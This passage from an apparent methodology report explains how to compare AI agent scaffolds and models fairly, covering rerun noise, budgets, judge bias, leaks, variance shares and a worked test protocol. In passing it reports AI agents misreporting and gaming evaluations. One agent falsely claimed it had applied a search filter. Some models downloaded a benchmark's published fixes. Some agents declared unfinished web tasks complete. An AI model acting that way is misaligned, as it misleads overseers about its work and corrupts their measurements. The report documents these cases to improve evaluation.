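Published averages don't show which tasks each agent completed, so they can't be used to pair the agents' results by task. A paired comparison also requires both agents to attempt identical tasks. Jarmak dropped a planned paired analysis after a review found that one agent would receive a modified copy of the code and the other the original. Two web agents that try to buy the same kettle a month apart may also face different tasks, because the shop could have changed its checkout page in between.

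### Scaffold changes compared with plain reruns

An agent often gets a different result when it repeats a task. In one of Jarmak's tests, one setup led another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly because of a single task. After three runs of each setup, the lead fell to 0.0035 and the advantage on that task disappeared. Jarmak also cites a study of 60,000 coding runs in which the scores of repeated single runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

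*What Does a Harness Buy?*, published in October 2026, compares scaffold effects with the effects of such reruns. It tests the scaffolds Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent with seven models. On 45 hard bug-fixing tasks, rerunning an unchanged agent changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Switching the scaffold also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%.

The agents' edits followed the same pattern. On a scale where 1 means that two runs edited exactly the same files, reruns scored 0.80, runs in different scaffolds 0.79 and runs with different models 0.74. The scaffolds also didn't each have tasks they reliably won. On 12 tasks, two scaffolds got different results in both of two runs, but the same scaffold won both times on only five. For two models, the same one won both times on 10 of 15 such tasks.

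Equal shares of changed outcomes don't prove that scaffolds have no effect. A steady gain of 2 or 3 points would hardly alter a 13% share, and 45 tasks are too few to reveal it. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points when averaged over four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Results for single models were less precise. In the first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In a repeat run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, which on its own would have counted as a significant scaffold effect.

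Some effects were much larger than rerun noise. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B, but 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks. The deficit with Qwen probably has to do with the limit on the length of a single reply. When a reply reached the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 runs ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit increased successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which is suggestive but could still be due to chance (p = 0.076).

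The clearest differences were in cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in success.

These results concern coding, with smaller tests on spreadsheets and data analysis, and they may understate how much scaffolds matter on the web. All three coding scaffolds let the model run shell commands, so it can read any file and make any edit. Web scaffolds differ more in what they let the model see and do. In HAL's data, moving a model between SeeAct and Browser-Use changed its score by 7.9 points on average, but without reruns, how much of that change was noise is unknown.

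### Other differences that can distort a comparison

An unequal budget is the easiest difference to overlook. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Qwen3.8-27B could work for up to ten hours per task in Claude Code but only 96 minutes in OpenCode. Nine OpenCode runs on the hard tasks hit the limit, and six of them failed. The researchers then gave OpenCode the longer limit, and it completed 32 of 89 attempts instead of 31, which showed that time was not the reason it trailed. On WebArena, however, Gemini 3 Flash's score did rise when Hajimiri and colleagues allowed it extra steps.

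Scaffolds with the same step limit can use different amounts of computing. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code gave the model an average of 75,286 tokens per step and OpenCode 35,039, so the same step limit would allow Claude Code about twice the input. One remedy is to save complete runs and recalculate the scores at several limits. A run that succeeded after 12 steps would normally also have succeeded under a limit of 15.

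The choice of judge can reverse a ranking, as in Yutori's tests. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts review 1,302 runs by four models on five web benchmarks, then compared the experts' verdicts with those from the benchmarks' own rules and from language models. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for the same WebArena runs.

| Model | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | WebArena's rules |
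|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1 | 64.1 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 50.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 18.4 |

The experts placed GPT-4o 9 points above Qwen2.5-VL, while both automatic methods, rules and model judges, placed Qwen first. Because all three methods scored the same runs, chance differences in the agents' behavior can't explain the reversal. The rules missed 44% of the successes that experts recognised across the five benchmarks. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that contained it. The model judges were too lenient, and at least 30% of the runs each one passed were failures according to the experts. In one case, a judge accepted an agent's false claim that it had applied a search filter.

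Grading errors can look like scaffold effects. A scaffold that tells the model to answer in as few words as possible could raise its score under WebArena's rules, and one that makes the model describe its success could raise its score with a model judge, even if neither completes more tasks.

Live websites add another source of error. Lù and colleagues had to replace the search engine where AssistantBench tasks start, because its homepage blocked automated browsers and made the tasks impossible. If a site blocks one scaffold's browser but not another's, the first scaffold will look worse for a reason unrelated to how it presents pages. A user might still care about that difference, so researchers should report blocked tasks separately instead of deleting them. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents on AssistantBench and two non-web benchmarks ran into an obstacle in the scaffold or environment,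 such as a crashing browser, in roughly 40% of failed tasks.

The model can change as well. After DeepSeek retired V4-Flash, its API began sending requests made under the old name to V4.1-Flash. A developer who tested one scaffold before the switch and another after it would have compared two models without knowing it.

A scaffold can also raise scores unfairly by exposing the agent to test examples or answers. Kapoor and colleagues found that a scaffold for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, had real test examples in its prompts, and they discarded its results. On AssistantBench, they found eight cases where an agent came across the stored answer online. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, early runs had internet access, and DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 312 of 439 runs, while Claude models did so in 4 of 445. Among the DeepSeek and Qwen runs, 96% of those that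 fetched the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. The researchers discarded these runs and cut off internet access. Web agents need the internet, so their developers have to block pages that contain the benchmark and search the logs for leaks.

Even a careful leaderboard can report incorrect costs. On October 5, 2026, HAL disclosed that it had counted some model replies twice, which doubled the reported cost and token use of some models but not others. At the time, it had not yet recalculated the figures. Kapoor and colleagues had reported that Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 cost nine times as much as SeeAct with GPT-5 ($1,577 compared with $171). The true ratio is less than five if the error affected only the Claude figure, and more than eighteen if it affected only the GPT-5 figure. Success rates don't depend on these costs.

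HAL's cost figures also leave out the discounts that companies give for repeated input. Agents resend most of their history at every step, and in *What Does a Harness Buy?* one company charged 29% of the normal price for repeated tokens while another charged 3%. Leaving out these discounts makes scaffolds with long histories look more expensive than they are.

### Why the shares of variance disagree

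Gundlach and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in HAL's results than models did. *General Agent Evaluation* found the reverse, and so did *MedicalHarness* on browser-based hospital tasks. The studies differ in what they controlled for and in which models and scaffolds they included.

Gundlach and colleagues analysed 18 models across HAL's benchmarks with a regression, which estimates how much of the variation in success each factor can account for. The benchmark and the logarithm of the price together accounted for about 52% of the variation. Adding a separate term for each scaffold improved the prediction more than adding one for each model.

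Strong models usually cost more, so controlling for price attributes to price some of the effect that a simple comparison would attribute to the model. The remaining effect is closer to value for money, and Gundlach and colleagues accordingly describe their result as one about price-performance. That may be what a buyer with a fixed budget wants to know, but it doesn't show which factor matters more for success alone. The prices also came from HAL's leaderboard, so they probably include the double counting.

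The regression may also favour scaffolds because most of HAL's scaffolds run on only one benchmark, so a scaffold's term can fit that benchmark closely, while each model gets a single term for all benchmarks. If a model is excellent at coding and poor at browsing, one term can't describe both, and the model's measured contribution shrinks. Gundlach and colleagues also caution that many of their results depend on comparing specialised scaffolds with one general-purpose scaffold. A weaker baseline would have made the specialised scaffolds look better.

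Ranges are hard to compare when the groups differ in size. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, where scores spanned 16.8 points across twelve models in one scaffold and 4.9 points across five scaffolds with one model. Twelve scores usually have a wider range than five, even if both groups vary equally. For normally distributed scores, the expected range is about 1.4 times as wide, so the difference in group size explains only part of the gap.

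The choice of models and scaffolds can determine the answer by itself, as these invented success rates show.

| Model | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Poor scaffold Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 56 | 30 |
| Model B | 56 | 52 | 26 |
| Weak model C | 30 | 26 | 0 |

With models A and B in scaffolds X and Y, changing either the model or the scaffold moves the score by 4 points, so each accounts for half of the variance. Adding the weak model C raises the model's share to 98%. Adding the poor scaffold Z instead raises the scaffold's share to 98%. With both C and Z added, each share returns to half. In all four cases, A scores 4 points higher than B, and X scores 4 points higher than Y.

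A variance share therefore describes only the models and scaffolds that were tested. A developer choosing between X and Y needs the 4-point difference and its uncertainty. Knowing whether the scaffold's share was 2% or 98% does not help with that choice.

### Deciding what caused a failure

Scores show how often agents fail, but a developer also wants to know whether to fix the scaffold or replace the model. *When Agents Fail*, from October 2026, records whether the agent solved the task and, separately, whether the run ended normally and left a result that the grader could evaluate. The share of runs that did so is the valid completion rate. The study does not attribute each failure to the scaffold or the model. It covers four scaffolds and up to four models, with four attempts at each task, on six benchmarks of coding, office work and similar tasks. None of the benchmarks takes place in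 a browser.

How a run ends suggests where to look for the problem. If it crashes or times out, the developer should check whether the model can use the scaffold's commands and how the scaffold recovers from errors. If it ends normally but leaves nothing to grade, the problem probably lies in how the agent stops or submits its work. If it ends properly with a wrong result, the developer should examine the plan and the actions. A run can also succeed at its task and still end abnormally, as 25 runs did on a set of 45 bug-fixing tasks.

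These categories alone don't show whether the model or the scaffold caused a failure, since a timeout can come from a slow model or a short limit. The study therefore compares each pairing's result with the averages for its model and scaffold. Kimi K2.7 averaged 77.2% valid completions across the four scaffolds, PI averaged 81.0% across three models, and the overall average was 79.0%. If the model and scaffold effects were additive, Kimi in PI would reach 77.2 + 81.0 − 79.0 = 79.2%. It reached 87.9%, so this pairing produced valid completions more often than expected from the two effects separately.

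Finishing properly did not mean doing the work. On ClawMark, which simulates office tasks over several days, Kimi produced these results:

| Scaffold | Valid completions (%) | Average score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 100.0 | 12.0 |
| PI | 99.3 | 11.9 |
| OpenCode | 88.0 | 70.4 |
| DeepAgents | 53.3 | 58.7 |

Kimi could evidently do many of these tasks, because it scored 70 in OpenCode. Codex and PI were not generally unsuitable either, since two other models scored between 53 and 63 in them. Kimi's failure in Codex and PI therefore came from the combination of model and scaffold, which could only be shown by running several models in each of several scaffolds.

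The researchers then looked for a cause in the logs. In 40.5% of Kimi's runs in PI, the model's reasoning included a plan to act, but its reply contained neither a command nor visible text. These empty replies don't seem to fully explain the low scores. The affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the others, and in Codex the average score was just as low even though the problem occurred in only 6.8% of runs. The researchers therefore traced the failure to the pairing of model and scaffold but did not find its full cause. A direct test would change one suspected feature, such as how the scaffold handles an empty reply, and rerun the same tasks.

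The same approach would suit web agents. In WebPageBench, agents in some scaffolds declared nearly every task finished, whether or not they had completed it. Declaring an incomplete task finished is the web equivalent of a run that ends properly with a wrong result.

### A worked protocol

Suppose a company runs a refund agent in an old scaffold, with either model A or model B, and is considering a new scaffold. It decides in advance that switching is worthwhile if the success rate rises by at least 5 points.

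1. The company divides its tasks by template. It uses 100 tasks to adjust prompts and settings, with equal effort for both scaffolds, and keeps 300 from other templates for the test.
2. On the 100 tasks, it runs each of the four pairings twice to see how often outcomes change. Suppose a plain rerun changes 15% of outcomes and a change of scaffold changes 20%.
3. It uses those rates to choose the number of runs, as explained below.
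4. It sets the same limits on steps, time and spending for all pairings, and gives them the same access to websites and APIs.
5. For each task, it runs the four pairings close together in random order, each with a fresh browser and account. If a site blocks one of them, it logs the block and later repeats the task with all four.
6. The same judge scores every run without knowing which model or scaffold produced it. People check a random sample from each pairing, to see whether the judge favours one.
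7. It compares the scaffolds task by task for each model, and then checks whether the gain differs between the models.

For step 3, let d be the share of outcomes that change with the scaffold, r the share that change in a plain rerun, and R the number of runs per pairing. The variance of the difference, per task, is approximately

(d − r) + r/R

Rerunning reduces only the second part. With one run on 300 tasks, the standard error is √(0.20/300), or 2.6 points, and the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of about 7 points. With three runs, the standard error falls to √(0.10/300), or 1.8 points, and the gain it could detect with the same probability falls to about 5 points. Even unlimited reruns would lower that gain only to 3.6 points, so detecting smaller gains would require more tasks.

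Running each of the four pairings three times takes 12 evaluations of 300 tasks each. At HAL's average of $450 per evaluation, they would cost about $5,400, or less if double counting inflated that average.

Suppose the company gets these invented results, in per cent:

| Model | Old scaffold | New scaffold | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 48 | 8 (4.4 to 11.6) |
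| Model B | 45 | 46 | 1 (−2.6 to 4.6) |

The new scaffold clearly helps model A, and the best estimate of the gain is 8 points. With model B, a gain of 5 points is unlikely, so the switch is probably not worthwhile. The two gains differ by 7 points, with an interval from about 2 to 12, so the benefit seems to depend on the model. This interval is wider than the one for either gain alone because it combines the uncertainty of both. An experiment just large enough to measure a scaffold effect is therefore usually too small to measure an interaction of the same size between scaffold and model. If many test tasks share templates, all these intervals should be wider.

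Model B led by 5 points in the old scaffold, and model A leads by 2 in the new one. The company shouldn't give A's lead much weight, because a 2-point difference could easily be due to chance.

### What a comparison should disclose

Jarmak recommends recording success, reliability, cost, response time, model, scaffold, prompts, permissions and prices separately, and choosing the decision rule before the test. For a web agent, readers also need to know which websites and judge were used. Results for each task are especially valuable because other researchers can use them to make paired comparisons with their own agents.

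| Subject | Details to publish |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider, reasoning setting and dates of the runs |
| Scaffold | Version, prompts, page format, permitted actions, memory, retries and any additional models |
| Limits | Maximum steps, time, input length, reply length and spending, and how many runs reached each limit |
| Tasks | Task list, templates, tasks used for tuning, and every exclusion with its reason |
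| Websites | Dates, location of the browser, starting pages, API access, and blocked or changed sites |
| Judge | Version, instructions, what it receives, and its agreement with people for each pairing |
| Results | Outcome of every run on every task, number of reruns, and uncertainty of each difference |
| Cost | New input, repeated input and output tokens, with the prices and their date |
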